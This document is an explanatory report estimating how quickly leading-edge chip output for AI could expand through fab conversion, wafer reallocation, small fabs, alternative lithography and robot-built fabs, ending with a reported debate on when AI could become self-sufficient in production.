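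Before the tools arrive, a company can also change which chips a fab will make. TSMC first planned its second Japanese fab for 6 nm and 7 nm chips, then considered 4 nm, and now plans to make 3 nm chips there from 2028.

Micron is the clearest example of a company buying an existing fab to save time. In January 2026 it agreed to buy a fab in Tongluo from Powerchip, a Taiwanese chipmaker, for $1.8 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Micron to Buy Taiwan Chip Fabrication Site for $1.8 Billion* (2026). Micron expected substantial DRAM output in the second half of 2027. *Micron Technology To Expand DRAM Capacity With Second Fab Plan* (Chowdhry, 2026) reports that the deal had closed by 17 March, ahead of schedule, and gave Micron about 28,000 square metres of cleanroom.

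Micron broke ground on its New York complex the day before it announced the purchase of Powerchip's Tongluo fab, Manufacturing Dive reports. The first New York fab should come online around 2030, two to three years after Tongluo. Tongluo already has a finished cleanroom, but Micron would still need most of two years to get much output from it. Powerchip is moving out gradually, so Micron has to install its tools in phases.

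### What an old building cannot take

An EUV scanner weighs well over 100 tonnes. It needs a strong floor, a high ceiling with lifting gear for assembly, and space on the level below for its laser and pumps. It also draws about a megawatt of power, so the 20 or so scanners in a large fab need around 20 megawatts.

Some of these shortcomings are easier to fix than others. A company can add a substation or enlarge the water plant without altering the cleanroom. But raising the ceiling or stiffening the floor against vibration can mean rebuilding much of the structure, which removes most of the reason for using an old fab.

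Older fabs may also handle smaller wafers, and tools made for those sizes cannot process the 300 mm wafers of a leading-edge fab. TSMC plans to close Fab 2 and Fab 5, which process 150 mm and 200 mm wafers, and use the space to support leading-edge products. It would gain no useful equipment, but it may use the floor space for packaging or testing.

An old fab can still do some of the steps in making a chip. Samsung is turning Line 12 in Hwaseong, which made an older kind of NAND, into an "end fab" for 1c DRAM, according to DIGITIMES (2026). Line 12 will add the metal wiring and carry out the last steps on the wafer, while other lines do the earlier steps. This relieves a bottleneck in Samsung's DRAM production. It also suggests a use for buildings that cannot house EUV scanners, although Samsung may have chosen Line 12 for reasons other than its age.

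Conversion also reduces output. Line 12 had been making 80,000 to 100,000 wafers a month, and Samsung was due to stop NAND production there as early as March 2026, according to TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Ends Last 2D NAND Line as Early as March* (2026). Stopping it would remove about a million wafers of NAND a year from world supply. Converting a line in sections keeps some of it running but takes longer.

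A converted line may also make fewer wafers than before. Suppose a 5 nm wafer needs 14 passes through an EUV scanner and a 3 nm wafer needs 20. Scanners that could handle 100 wafers a day at 5 nm would handle only 70 at 3 nm. Some of the lost 5 nm wafers would have become AI chips, because Nvidia's Blackwell processors use a process from the 5 nm family. Chiam and colleagues expected Nvidia to ship more Blackwell processors in 2026 than Rubin processors, their 3 nm successors.

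There are few suitable buildings, especially in a boom. Chiam and colleagues expect TSMC's lack of cleanroom space to keep 3 nm wafers scarce for two years. In October 2026 TSMC was even discussing whether it could use capacity at Terafab, though Wei insisted that TSMC would have to run the fab.

### How many wafers AI could take from other products

Phones, computers and network equipment use many of the same kinds of wafers as AI chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used only about 12% of the world's 3–5 nm wafers for AI chips in 2025. AI's total share was somewhat higher, because the estimate excludes several other designers, including Meta, Microsoft and Huawei.

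If AI uses a share *a* of the wafers and takes over a fraction *m* of the rest, its supply grows by a factor of

[a + m(1 − a)] ÷ a

If AI chips start with 12% of wafers, switching half of the other wafers to AI would give them 4.7 times as many ((0.12 + 0.44) ÷ 0.12). But AI's share has since risen quickly. Chiam and colleagues put it at just under 60% of TSMC's 3 nm wafers in 2026 and 86% in 2027, including the central processors and network chips used in AI data centres.

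AI would use roughly a third of all 3 nm and 5 nm wafers in 2026, by a rough estimate. In the last quarter of 2025, factories worldwide were making about 1.8 million 3 nm wafers and 2.6 million 5 nm wafers a year, according to Epoch AI. If AI took 60% of the 3 nm wafers and about 400,000 of the 5 nm wafers, roughly as many 5 nm wafers as it used in 2025, it would have about 1.5 million of the 4.4 million. This estimate leaves out 2 nm wafers and any growth during 2026.

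| AI's share at the start | If AI takes a quarter of the other wafers | If it takes half | If it takes all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% (3–5 nm, 2025) | 2.8 times | 4.7 times | 8.3 times |
| One third (3–5 nm, 2026, rough) | 1.5 times | 2 times | 3 times |
| 60% (3 nm, 2026) | 1.2 times | 1.3 times | 1.7 times |
| 86% (3 nm, 2027 forecast) | 1.04 times | 1.1 times | 1.2 times |

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) points out that AI companies can get more wafers by outbidding other buyers. Chiam and colleagues say TSMC already gives AI companies priority over makers of consumer electronics, though TSMC denies favouring some customers over others. TSMC's revenue from phone chips rose by about 5% between the first and third quarters of 2026, while its revenue from high-performance computing, which includes AI, rose by about 45%. Measured by revenue, AI has mostly taken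 the growth in TSMC's output rather than wafers already used for phones.

Chiam and colleagues calculate that a quarter of the 437,000 3 nm wafers meant for smartphones in 2026 could yield about 700,000 Rubin processors or 1.5 million of Google's TPU v7 chips. Those chips would also need memory and packaging. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips already used more than 90% of the supply of both high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and TSMC's advanced packaging in 2025. Switching wafers from phone processors to AI chips would therefore not have helped much that year.

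Packaging has since become easier to get, but memory is still scarce. Chiam and colleagues estimate that if shipments of consumer devices fell by 25%, the DRAM this freed would equal nearly 80% of the HBM that AI chips need in 2026. But HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity per bit as ordinary DRAM, and nearly four times with the newest generation, so the freed wafers would add only about 20–27% to the HBM supply. Even a 50% fall would add only 40–53%.

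Memory would therefore limit the increase in AI chips to well below the threefold rise that processor wafers alone might allow. Memory makers also have less reason than before to switch from ordinary DRAM to HBM, because shortages have made DRAM about as profitable. AI companies would probably have to pay more for HBM to persuade them to switch.

### Why conversion matters most at the start

AI could help with conversion before capable robots exist, because much of the work is digital. Companies must rework a finished chip design to move it to another node. If AI could redesign an AI processor in weeks rather than years for whichever node had spare wafer capacity, a shortage at 3 nm would matter less. AI could also design processors that need less HBM, though these might run some AI models more slowly.

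Better yield would add chips without extra wafers. In the simple defect model, halving the number of defects would raise the yield of the largest AI processors from 45% to 67%, giving about 50% more working chips per wafer. The real gain would be smaller because designers already sell many processors with faulty sections switched off.

Robots would help more with empty cleanrooms. In the compressed schedule for full automation with today's technology, installing and qualifying tools takes four months. If the fab copied an existing process and needed only two 23-day learning cycles, it could reach mature yield about five and a half months after the decision. With AI-directed human labour, the same steps would take a little under ten months.

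Converting an existing fab is the most plausible way to bring one into production "in months", but this assumes that the cleanroom is finished and the tools are on hand. Because new EUV scanners are in short supply, a company in a hurry might have to take tools from another line and lose that line's output.

A new fab that copied the same process would take about 15 months under full automation and 29 with AI-directed human labour. Until then, any extra chips would have to come from existing fabs or projects already under way. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that it takes months to bring new technology into existing fabs and years to build new ones. It predicts that developers who want fast progress will start with the options that have the shortest delays.

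But a company can switch phone-chip capacity to AI chips only once. If AI started with a third of leading-edge wafers, switching half of the rest would double its supply, which is about three years of growth at 25% a year. Switching everything that remained would add only another 50%.

The size of this reserve also depends on when capable AI arrives. If Chiam and colleagues are right about 2027, ordinary competition will have used up most of the 3 nm reserve before 2028. Phone makers are moving to 2 nm, which would leave some phone wafers to displace at that node, but AI chips are moving to it too. SemiAnalysis projects that Apple, which took almost all of TSMC's 3 nm output at first, will get less than half of TSMC's 2 nm output.

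## Small fabs and other ways of making chips

Once AI companies have taken over the suitable buildings and tools, more output requires new fabs, and some companies want to build a different kind. Conventional fabs are slow to build partly because they are enormous and partly because each one is a separate engineering project. If fabs were small and identical, a factory could mass-produce them like cars and ship them to buyers. Robots would probably learn this repetitive work before they could run a one-off building site.

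Small fabs would have to print equally fine patterns to replace a large fab for AI chips, and together match its output without costing far more per chip. Of the designs in the table below, only one, a full-sized fab, has reached a leading-edge node so far.

| Design | What is different | Finest features so far | Use in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal Fab, Japan | Half-inch wafers, small tools, no cleanroom | 500 nm | Prototypes and teaching |
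| CubeFabs, US | Prefabricated modules | Not aimed at fine logic chips | Planned for power devices |
| Fab2 (formerly Atomic Semi), US | Mass-produced small fabs | About 300 nm, in a founder's earlier work | Developing its tools and fabs |
| Rapidus, Japan | One wafer at a time in every tool | 2 nm test transistors | Pilot production |

### From half-inch wafers to Rapidus

Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST) developed Minimal Fab, a chip production system, with about 50 companies. Its wafers are 12.5 mm across, and each tool is 30 cm wide and 144 cm tall. The wafer travels between tools in a sealed capsule, so the room does not have to be a cleanroom. *Ultra-Small Semiconductor Industrial System* (Hara, 2020) reports that a line can complete at least 20 steps in an eight-hour day, so it can finish a simple 80-step process in about four days. Pumping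 the air out of the loading chamber takes only a minute because the chamber holds about one cubic centimetre.

At that pace, a line running day and night would complete 1,000 steps in 17 days, while an ordinary 2 nm wafer takes about 120 days. But nobody has built half-inch tools for a 2 nm process. Minimal Fab's lithography prints features of about 500 nm, a size large fabs reached in the early 1990s. Its best-known product is a working circuit of about 1,000 transistors, described in JAXA's *Succeeded in Prototyping Integrated Circuits (ICs) with a Small-Volume Production System* (2019).

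An AI processor with 100 billion transistors would cover roughly two square metres if it were made at 500 nm. This estimate uses the figure in *Nanomodular Electronics* (2023) of about 1.45 million transistors per square millimetre for a 90 nm chip. It assumes that density is inversely proportional to the square of the feature size, which gives about 47,000 per square millimetre at 500 nm. The AIST line that Hara describes handled 5,000 wafers a year, each with about one square centimetre of usable area, so it would take more than four years to make one processor.

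Finer printing would solve only part of the problem, because the wafers are also too small for the largest AI processors. Those processors cover about eight square centimetres, while the largest square chip that fits on a 12.5 mm wafer covers 0.78. Designers would have to split each processor into at least 11 pieces and connect them.

Japan is now using Minimal Fab mainly to train people. The newest version is a shipping container with three machines that coat, expose and develop a wafer. GeekRadar's *Japan’s mobileFab puts a chipmaking lesson on a truck* (2026) reports that students would print the wiring on wafers whose transistors AIST had already made, and that the container's tour should start around April 2027. Richter's *Japan bringt die Chipfertigung auf die Straße* (2026) says the aim is to help meet the growing demand for skilled workers.

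CubeFabs is the new name of Nanotronics, an American maker of inspection equipment. It plans to ship prefabricated fab modules in containers and says each fab could be built in under a year, according to Fudzilla's *Start-up wants to build Lego-like chip factories*. Its first product will be gallium oxide power devices. Its announcement of the new name mentions no operating fab. Tom's Hardware's *Nanotronics promises modular, shippable chip fab facilities powered by Nvidia GPUs* concludes that buyers will not be making processors with these modules soon.

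Fab2 is the most direct attempt to mass-produce fabs. The chip designer Jim Keller and Sam Zeloof, who had made chips in his parents' garage as a teenager, founded it as Atomic Semi in 2022. The company makes its own tools, down to the pumps and valves, and has a site in Lockhart, Texas, for what it calls a "fab fab", according to Tom's Hardware's *Jim Keller's startup is building a factory to mass-produce small semiconductor fabs*. It wants to deliver prototypes within hours. Zeloof made the 300 nm features in the garage before the company existed, so they are little evidence of what its fabs will be able to print.

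Rapidus keeps the 300 mm wafer and the EUV scanner but processes wafers one at a time at every step. Its rivals also use single-wafer tools, as SiliconANGLE (2025) notes, but still process wafers in batches for some steps. According to Shilov's *Japanese chipmaker Rapidus begins test production of 2nm circuits*, Rapidus accepts higher initial costs and slower processing in return for better control and, it hopes, better yield.

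Faster wafer cycles have not made Rapidus's overall project fast. The company broke ground in September 2023, James reports, and plans to start volume production in the second half of Japan's 2027 fiscal year. That would be 49 to 54 months after groundbreaking, compared with 42 to 44 for TSMC's first Arizona fab. The comparison puts Rapidus at a disadvantage because it is developing its first node, while TSMC copied an existing one.

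### Sealing the wafer instead of the room

Elon Musk has promoted the idea of keeping wafers sealed at all times in a leading-edge fab, so that the room around them could be dirty. Existing fabs already partly do this by carrying wafers in closed pods and keeping the air inside the tools cleaner than the air in the room. Minimal Fab shows that keeping wafers sealed throughout production works, at least for simple chips with large features.

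A sealed design could save some of the time and money that go into a cleanroom. Crews would still have to control temperature and vibration and connect every tool to its power, gases and liquids. Repairs would also be difficult, because opening a tool in a dusty room exposes its inner surfaces. In the compressed schedule for full automation with today's technology, all of construction takes six months. Leaving out the cleanroom would save only part of that time, and none if the scanners were late.

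### Why fabs grew large

Chipmakers build large fabs mainly because the tools are expensive and a fab can't buy part of one. By the earlier estimate, one EUV scanner can make 590,000 passes a year, enough for about 2,500 wafers a month at 20 passes each. If the scanner costs $350 million and lasts five years, it adds about $2,400 to the cost of each wafer at that volume, but nearly $12,000 in a fab that starts only 500 wafers a month.

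A small fab needs at least one of every essential tool, even if it can't keep them all busy. Leaving a tool idle also means losing the output it could have contributed to. A scanner sold for $225 million can help produce more than $650 million worth of finished wafers a year, according to SemiAnalysis' *How to Kill 2 Monopolies with 1 Tool*.

Large fabs have other advantages:

- With several tools of each kind, a fab can keep running when one breaks down, and wafers can go to whichever tool is free. Semiconductor Digest's *Japan explores the minifab manufacturing model*, an older article, warns that a small fab would struggle to match a large one's cycle time.
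- A larger wafer carries more chips through each step. A 300 mm wafer has 2.25 times the area of a 200 mm one, and many steps take about as long for either.
- Pipes, tanks and water plants cost less per unit of capacity when they are bigger. Engineers often assume that doubling a plant's capacity raises its cost by only about half.
- The company can spread the cost of engineers, plant design and process development over more wafers.

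Even Rapidus is counting on higher volume to lower its cost per wafer, James reports. It plans to start with 6,000 wafers a month and reach about 25,000 within a year.

Mitchell Hsing, who runs the small-fab company InchFab, argues in TechRadar's *Just imagine what could get done* that small wafers can be economic, because how fully a fab uses its equipment matters more than the size of its wafers. He says InchFab can often compete on price with foundries that use 200 mm wafers. InchFab offers a full line for $5–10 million, according to SEMI, and delivery in as little as six months, according to ISIG's *Mitchell Hsing, Ph.D*. If the company's figures are right, this is a real example of a fab sold "in months". But InchFab's customers want small numbers of specialised devices, such as sensors, which would leave a large fab mostly idle.

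Minimal Fab's developers want a line to cost a thousandth as much as a conventional fab. Its wafers also have roughly a thousandth of the area, so, as Hara acknowledges, the investment per unit of wafer area would be no lower. In 2020 a line still cost about a hundredth as much as a conventional fab, or about ten times as much per unit of wafer area. Hara expected mass production of the tools to close that gap.

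According to Nanoindustry, the developers say a line can process about 10,000 half-inch wafers a week, roughly a hundred times what AIST's prototyping line handled. Even at that rate, about 800 lines would be needed to process as much silicon as a fab that starts 50,000 large wafers a month. They would cost $4–8 billion at the target price of $5–10 million each, and ten times that at the 2020 price. Cost alone therefore doesn't rule out building many small fabs, provided that someone can mass-produce the tools and that the tools can print fine enough patterns.

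Nearly free labour and design would remove some of the reasons for building large fabs. AI could run 800 small lines without 800 teams of engineers, and it would cost little to design a plant or develop a process for a few thousand wafers. If robots also made tools cheaply, chipmakers could afford to leave more of them idle.

But cheap labour does not relieve a shortage of tools. Eighty small fabs with one EUV scanner each would produce no more wafers than four large fabs with 20 each, and probably fewer, because a fab with only one scanner stops when that scanner breaks. Either arrangement would use nearly all the EUV scanners that ASML plans to make in 2027. A small fab could open as soon as its only scanner arrived, but a large fab can also start with one section and add the rest later. Small fabs would therefore help most if they did not need EUV scanners.

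### The electron-beam limit

An electron beam can draw a pattern directly on the resist. It needs no mask and can print finer features than an EUV scanner, but it is slow. The exposure time for one layer is

t = D × A ÷ I

where D is the dose (the electric charge the resist needs per unit of area), A is the area and I is the beam current. A 300 mm wafer has an area of 707 square centimetres. With a dose of 30 microcoulombs per square centimetre and a current of one microampere, exposing all of it takes

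30 × 707 ÷ 1 ≈ 21,200 seconds

or 5.9 hours. A pattern that covers half the wafer would take half as long. The same formula gives 2.6 hours for a 200 mm wafer, which agrees with the two to three hours that Semiconductor Digest's *Minifab key to low-cost chip production* reported for the machines of its day.

An EUV scanner can expose well over a hundred wafers an hour under its specified conditions. The table shows how many beams it would take to match various speeds, ignoring the time to load and align wafers.

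| Wafers per hour | Exposure time per wafer | Beams at 1 microampere each | Beams at 1 nanoampere each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 hour | 6 | 5,900 |
| 75 | 48 seconds | 440 | 440,000 |
| 150 | 24 seconds | 880 | 880,000 |
| 230 | 16 seconds | 1,360 | 1.36 million |

The last column is more realistic for leading-edge chips. Electrons repel each other, so a strong beam spreads out and blurs the pattern. For the finest features, each beam can carry only around a nanoampere. The machine also has to control all the beams at once. At five nanometres per spot, a wafer has 2.8 million billion spots, so matching 150 wafers an hour means setting nearly 120 trillion spots a second.

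Lowering the dose would save time but make the pattern less reliable. At 30 microcoulombs per square centimetre, about 190 electrons land on a square ten nanometres wide. That number varies randomly by around 7%, or about 15% for a square half as wide. Finer features therefore tend to need a higher dose, which makes printing even slower.

Engineers have been working on machines with many beams for years. Mask makers already use machines with about 250,000 beams, but these still take hours to draw a single mask. Mapper, a Dutch company that wanted to print wafers with thousands of beams, went bankrupt in 2018, and ASML bought its patents. Multibeam, an American company, has sold a machine with several electron-beam columns to National Tsing Hua University in Taiwan, which will use it for research and training.

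Robots might instead build huge numbers of simple electron-beam machines. A machine with a single one-microampere beam running 90% of the time could expose about 1,300 layers a year. A large fab needs 12 million EUV passes a year, so replacing its scanners would take 9,000 such machines. Those scanners would cost $6–8 billion, so each electron-beam machine would have to cost less than about $700,000–900,000. Very cheap labour could conceivably make that possible, but not with beams that have to be a thousand times weaker.

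Electron beams could still speed up process development, because engineers could change a test pattern without waiting about nine and a half days for a new mask. Exposing the pattern on 1% of a wafer takes three and a half minutes at a beam current of one microampere, or about two and a half days at one nanoampere.

### X-rays, stamps and accelerators

Substrate, a start-up in San Francisco, wants to print chips with X-rays from a particle accelerator. X-rays have a shorter wavelength than EUV light, so in principle they can print finer patterns. Substrate claims a resolution equivalent to 2 nm-class processes at a tenth of the cost of EUV, according to Tom's Hardware's *American startup Substrate promises 2nm-class chipmaking with particle accelerators*. Heise's *Chip lithography with X-rays aims to challenge ASML and TSMC* reports that the company also plans to build whole fabs around the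 technology.

These claims concern resolution, but a production machine also has to align each layer with the one below, print quickly and cause very few defects. Hutcheson (2025), in *The Chip Insider®– Substrate X-Ray Lithography*, was openly sceptical and pointed out that Substrate had $100 million in funding and no product for sale when it announced its plans in October 2025. Substrate promises cheaper leading-edge wafers but has not yet demonstrated them.

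Nanoimprint lithography presses a patterned stamp into soft resist, which then hardens, instead of using light to form the pattern. Canon sells a machine that does this and says it can print lines 14 nm wide, fine enough for a 5 nm-class process. The machine needs none of Zeiss's EUV mirrors, which makes it attractive if scanners are scarce. But the stamp touches the wafer, so a trapped particle can damage the stamp and spoil every chip it prints afterwards. Stamps also wear out, and each layer still has to line up with the others.

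An accelerator can also make ordinary EUV light. In a free-electron laser, magnets bend a beam of fast electrons back and forth so that it gives off intense light. One laser could supply several scanners, replacing their tin-drop light sources, and might let each scanner print more wafers. But the scanners would still need Zeiss's mirrors, and a fault in the laser could stop every scanner it supplies. Musk has promoted free-electron lasers too, but Terafab will start with a conventional ASML scanner, Tom's Hardware reports.

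### How long a new method would take

ASML's technology took decades to develop, according to Bloomberg Government's *Thiel-Backed Chip Startup Is Seeking to Crack ASML Dominance* (2025). Minimal Fab had far easier targets, but still took 11 years to get from the first proposal in 2008 to the 1,000-transistor circuit in 2019. AI could shorten this development by running many experiments at once and designing better machines between rounds. But a new way of printing also needs suitable resists and inspection tools, and engineers then have to develop a complete chip process around it.

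If full automation cut Minimal Fab's 11 years of development by 70%, as in the compressed fab schedule, it would still take more than three years. An ordinary fab built under the same assumptions would reach mature yield in 18 months, or 33 if its tools did not arrive until month 24. The first robot-built fabs will therefore probably use EUV scanners, unless one of today's alternatives is already close to working. A new method would be more useful for later fabs, especially if its machines had no part as hard to make as Zeiss's mirrors.

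## Robots that build tools, fabs and more robots

If the first robot-built fabs use conventional tools, robots will have to take over the work people now do to construct the building and to make and connect the tools. They would have less to take over in running the fab, because wafers already move through it with almost no human handling.

In a modern fab, overhead vehicles carry sealed pods of wafers from tool to tool. Software chooses the next tool for each lot, checks its settings, loads the recipe and adjusts it using measurements from earlier steps. People still supply parts and maintain the tools and the building's equipment, according to *삼성 “반도체 공장 무인화”… 로봇팀 꾸렸다* (ETNews, 2026), a Korean newspaper report.

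Building a fab takes far more manual work than running one. By Exyte's figures, crews work 30 to 40 million hours and make about 100,000 connections (50 for each of 2,000 tools). Toolmakers and their suppliers also depend on skilled manual workers, especially for parts such as EUV mirrors. Replacing the people in a running fab with robots would save wages but add little output, because the tools would process wafers at the same speed. Robots could increase output much more by building new fabs and their tools.

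### Robots at work in 2026

Walking robots in fabs today mostly do inspections. GlobalFoundries, an American maker of older types of chip, uses two four-legged Spot robots under the cleanroom of its Singapore plant. The robots completed more than 90,000 inspections between April and November with a 99% success rate, according to Evertiq's *GlobalFoundries to test Atlas humanoid robots in its fabs* (2026).

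Intel's robot dog carries out 16 kinds of inspection. *From Reactive to Prescriptive* (Robison, Unwin and Kovalchick) describes how the robot detected hot water moving through a boiler pump that was switched off. Technicians then isolated the pump and found a failed gasket. Intel's engineers suggest adding an arm so that technicians could turn valves remotely, but this is still an idea.

A 99% success rate is good enough for inspection, because the robot can look again, but it would be poor for connecting tools. If 1% of a fab's 100,000 connections were faulty, crews would have to find and fix 1,000 of them, including some in pipes that carry toxic gas.

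Trials of more difficult work are due soon. GlobalFoundries will start testing Atlas, a humanoid robot, in early 2027. The main test will probably be whether Atlas can move and work reliably among tightly packed equipment and pipes, according to *자동차 공장 밖으로 나온 아틀라스* (iNews24, 2026). Samsung plans to evaluate robots in 2027 and put them to work in its fabs from 2028, ETNews reports. Their first job will probably be preventive maintenance, the routine servicing of tools, according to *Samsung builds fab robot team, targets chip equipment maintenance* (Wang, 2026).

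Construction robots are further along. Bedrock Robotics, an American start-up, fits sensors and computers to ordinary excavators so that they can dig without an operator. The company says it began doing this for paying customers in mid-August 2026, on projects that include a water treatment plant in Nevada, according to Move the Needle's *Bedrock Robotics raises $600 million as autonomous excavators enter paid service* (2026). None of the projects it names is a fab. Site preparation and excavation take six of the 34 months in Micron's construction plan for New York, so doing them twice as fast would save at most three months.

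*New construction robots gain traction on jobsites* (Thibault, 2026) reports that small machines that repeat one task have had the most success on building sites, though this is starting to change. There is much less public evidence that robots can connect a fab's tools or assemble an EUV scanner.

### Closure

Closure is the share of an automated industry's inputs that it can make itself. A robot factory that makes its own frames and motors but buys chips from outside has only partial closure. Forethought expects a whole set of factories to copy itself by making parts for machines that make parts for other machines. It does not expect individual robots to copy themselves.

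An industry that makes a high share of its own inputs may not grow fast. By Dylan Patel's figures, EUV scanners account for about 2.4% of the cost of a gigawatt of AI data centres. An industry that made everything else would have a closure of nearly 98% by value, but it could not expand its output of leading-edge chips much faster than ASML supplied scanners.

How much damage a missing part does depends on whether fabs use it once or continually.

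| Missing part | What stops | How soon | Way around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV mirror | Production of new scanners, while most existing ones keep running | When the stock of finished mirrors runs out | A new mirror factory |
| Vacuum valve | Production of new tools, and any existing tool whose valve fails | When spares run out | Another machine shop or a redesigned part |
| Photoresist | Nearly all wafer production, in old and new fabs | Within months, because fabs use it on every wafer and it does not keep for long | Another chemical supplier, once engineers have tested its resist |

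Robots do not need to make everything themselves as long as people are willing to supply what the robots cannot make. Human workers could keep making photoresist for years without causing delays, provided they could make enough. Robots are most useful where human suppliers cannot expand quickly, which for leading-edge fabs probably means optics.

### The start-up sequence

Robots have to be built before they can build fabs in large numbers. The table below shows a plausible order of events, though the stages would overlap.

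| Stage | What it has to wait for |
|---|---|
| AI directs human workers | AI that understands the work, and people willing to follow its instructions |
| Car factories switch to making robots | New production lines, and enough gears, motors and hands |
| Robots work on building sites | Robots that can handle pipes and cables reliably |
| Robots work in the plants of toolmakers and their suppliers | Many more robots, and knowledge of how skilled workers do each job |
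| Robots build and equip many fabs at once | Extra tools from the expanded suppliers |

Forethought estimates that AI-directed human labour could raise physical output about tenfold. Individual workers would become about twice as productive and firms about three times as productive, and twice as many people would do manual work. Shulman similarly argued in his interview with Dwarkesh Patel that even in an advanced factory, workers spend most of their time looking at things and deciding what to do, so an AI that did the thinking could make much more use of their hands.

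Shulman added that his estimate excludes the time it would take to build new tools for all these workers. That is a serious omission for fabs because scanners are in short supply.

### How fast robot production could grow

Denain and Rivière (2026) wrote the most detailed study of the next stage, *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, for Epoch AI. They estimated how many robots of each type were made in 2025 and how quickly production had been doubling since 2022.

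| Type | Made in 2025 | Doubling time of yearly production |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |

Denain and Rivière warn against relying on the figure for humanoids. Production started from almost nothing, and most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing because the robots cannot yet do much useful work.

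Earlier emergencies are a guide to what a sudden rise in demand might do. The growth figures below show how many times larger production became each year. The last column is the later figure divided by the earlier one.

| Product | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 times | 2.8 times | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 times | 4.47 times | 1.7 |
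| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 times | 1.91 times | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | About 1 | 4.65 times | 4.7 |
| Small piloted drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 times | 1.32 times | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | About 1 | 1.7 times | 1.7 |

Denain and Rivière think a speedup of 1.4 to 2.2 times is the best guide for robots. Quadruped production already grows about 2.3-fold a year. Multiplying that by 2.2 gives fivefold growth a year, which means production doubles about every five months. For arms, drones and wheeled robots, they get doubling times of 10 to 16 months.

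During World War II, car makers converted their plants to build tanks and planes, and they could do much the same for robots. Davidson noted that leading-edge chips are different, so synthetic rubber is a better comparison for fabs. The US had to build that industry from almost nothing, which took four years even with plenty of government money.

Denain and Rivière think a new robot factory in China could take six to nine months to build if money were not a constraint. They expect two years or more in most Western countries. For comparison, Tesla's Shanghai plant made its first trial cars eight months after groundbreaking. Refitting a car plant in the West is faster than building a new factory and takes six to ten months. Ford converted a plant in Louisville to electric vehicles in eight to ten months.

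By one estimate, making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet of factory space, equal to 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. This assumes that factories reach 60% of the output per square foot that Agility, an American manufacturer, is targeting. Agility's plant now makes at most 500 robots a year, a twentieth of its target. The assumption is still reasonable, because car factories already make about as many vehicles per square foot as it requires for robots.

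The scarcest components are precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement of a joint. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers, one essential type, each year. A basic humanoid needs six, so current supply would be enough for 500,000 humanoids a year, about 30 times production in 2025. More dexterous hands could triple the number of reducers per robot and cut that limit to under 200,000. Installing tools requires dexterous hands, and Shulman also expected hands to be the scarcest part of a robot.

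Reducer production should be much easier to scale up than EUV mirror production, because reducers are made to micrometre tolerances and do not need cleanrooms. Denain and Rivière think a surge in demand could raise reducer output 10- to 30-fold. If the surge began at the end of 2027, they think making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year would be clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million would be plausible.

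Superhuman AI could probably beat these forecasts, because they assume that people manage the expansion and that robots do not help to build more robots. But Shulman's figure of a billion robots a year is at least 100 times higher than the forecasts. If each humanoid used six planetary reducers, building a billion a year would take 6 billion reducers, 2,000 times current annual production. Converting the car industry would provide buildings and assembly lines, but gear makers would also have to expand enormously.

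### When robots would need more fabs

Robots need chips, so the fabs that robots are supposed to build could eventually limit robot production. Suppose each robot needs one advanced processor and a wafer yields 100 working ones. Ten million robots a year would then take 100,000 wafers, about 2% of the 4.4 million 3 nm and 5 nm wafers that factories were making each year at the end of 2025. A billion robots a year would take 10 million wafers, more than twice that total.

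Existing fabs could therefore make the chips for the first waves of robots, if robot makers could outbid other buyers. The calculation leaves out memory and the data-centre chips that would train and direct the robots, so shortages could begin well before robot production reached a billion a year.

### The first robot-built fab

The compressed schedule for full automation assumed that capable robots already existed. Including the time to make them changes the comparison with human crews.

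Building a fab takes up to 8,000 workers at a time, so the 16,000 humanoids made in 2025 would be enough to build two fabs at once if AI could make them work as well as people. The supply chain would need far more. If each of ASML's roughly ten thousand direct and indirect suppliers needed 100 robots, they would need a million in total.

The table below compares three ways to build the first fab, using the earlier schedules. It assumes that making enough new robots takes 20 months, with eight months to convert car plants and a year of production. The year is a guess. Months are counted from when AI can first direct the work.

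| Who builds the fab | Project starts | Tools arrive | Mature yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| People directed by AI | Month 0 | Month 24 | Month 40 |
| Robots with today's bodies | Month 0 | Month 24 | Month 33 |
| New robots, which also speed up toolmaking | Month 20 | Month 32 | Month 41 |

A company would gain nothing on its first fab by waiting for better robots, so it would do better to start with human crews and add robots as they became available. The new robots would be an advantage later, when they could build many fabs at once and supply them with tools. Each of those fabs would take about 21 months from the decision to build to mature yield, if automation shortened toolmaking as much as assumed in the earlier estimate.

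### Whether AI could do without people

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee debate a much more demanding milestone, "self-sufficient AI", meaning AI systems that could maintain themselves and keep growing in number if every human died. Cotra works at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Lee is a journalist who has written about robotics for years. Self-sufficient AI would need full closure, with the AI systems running every step of production from mines to fabs.

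Cotra thinks this is more likely than not to happen within ten years. Lee thinks there is less than a 10% chance of it happening within 20 years. Lee's median estimate is 50 years, with a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

Much of their disagreement about fabs concerns tacit knowledge, the know-how that skilled workers have but nobody has written down. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs, because thousands of the missing workers knew details such as which setting stops a particular machine from causing a particular fault.

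Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because automating chip production is profitable, and that more general AI could learn an unfamiliar job from textbooks and trial and error, even if it did the job badly at first.

Recent fabs give some support to each view. TSMC quickly achieved good yields in Arizona, which suggests that know-how can transfer fast when the company that has it runs the new fab. Rapidus had to learn much more for itself and has struggled. Slow learning cycles would also limit the trial and error that Cotra describes.

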